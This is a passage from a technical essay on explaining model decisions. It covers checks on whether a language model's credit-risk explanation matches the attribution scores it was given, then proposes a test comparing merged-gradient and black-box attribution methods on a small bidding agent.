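The text failed all three checks. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and venture, although all three had negative scores (−0.009, −0.057 and −0.072), meaning they lowered the risk. It omitted the loan amount, whose score of 0.33 was about three times the next largest. The text reversed three of the four factors it named. Pratama and Tseng say at one point that it reversed three of the four factors provided as input, but age wasn't one of those.

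They suspect that the language model followed its own assumptions about credit, for instance that ventures are risky, instead of the numbers in the prompt. They acknowledge that one case can't show how often this happens, and a current model might do much better than Phi-2. Still, instructions in a prompt clearly don't guarantee that a model will follow them. They recommend running the three checks on every explanation and using a fixed template if any check fails. The checks take little compute once a program has worked out what the text claims about each factor, but that step may be harder than they suggest.

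Passing these checks would show only that the text matches the attribution scores. If the scores misdescribe the pipeline, an accurate summary of them will too, so the lender still has to test the scores.

### A test that could compare merging with black-box methods

The comparison suggested earlier, on a small bidding agent with four visible inputs, could check each method's explanations against the original agent's behavior. Each method would explain the same individual bids relative to a fixed set of past auctions. The researcher would then use the attributions to predict how far the bid falls when each group of inputs returns to its baseline values, and compare the predictions with the actual changes in the original agent's bid. Four inputs form only 15 groups, so the test could cover them all.

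The two-ad example has three groups, and this test separates methods that a ranking test couldn't.

| Method | Predicted fall, $x_1$ reset (actual 0) | Predicted fall, $x_2$ reset (actual 0.45) | Predicted fall, both reset (actual 0.50) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged gradients | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.197 |
| Smoothed choice | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.043 |
| Credit passing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.017 |
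| Shapley values | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.017 |

The test is biased towards Shapley values, because KernelSHAP obtains them by fitting the effects of such resets. Squaring the errors would strengthen this bias and break their tie with credit passing. The results would therefore show how much accuracy a merged model loses when the question is about resets, but they wouldn't prove that this is the right question. A second part of the test could use small changes to the actual input, where the merged model's gradients should have the advantage.

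The researcher should use the same random draws for every query about a given bid and give the methods equal computing time, including the time to build and check the merged model. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute with 40 inputs, but the test still works on a random sample of groups of inputs.

An evaluation should report results separately for bids where the agent chose the same ad as at the baseline and bids where it chose a different one. If merged gradients are accurate only when the ad stayed the same, an operator could use them for those bids and use the slower black-box queries for the rest. The operator can tell which bids are which by running the allocation model once on the baseline and once on the actual input.
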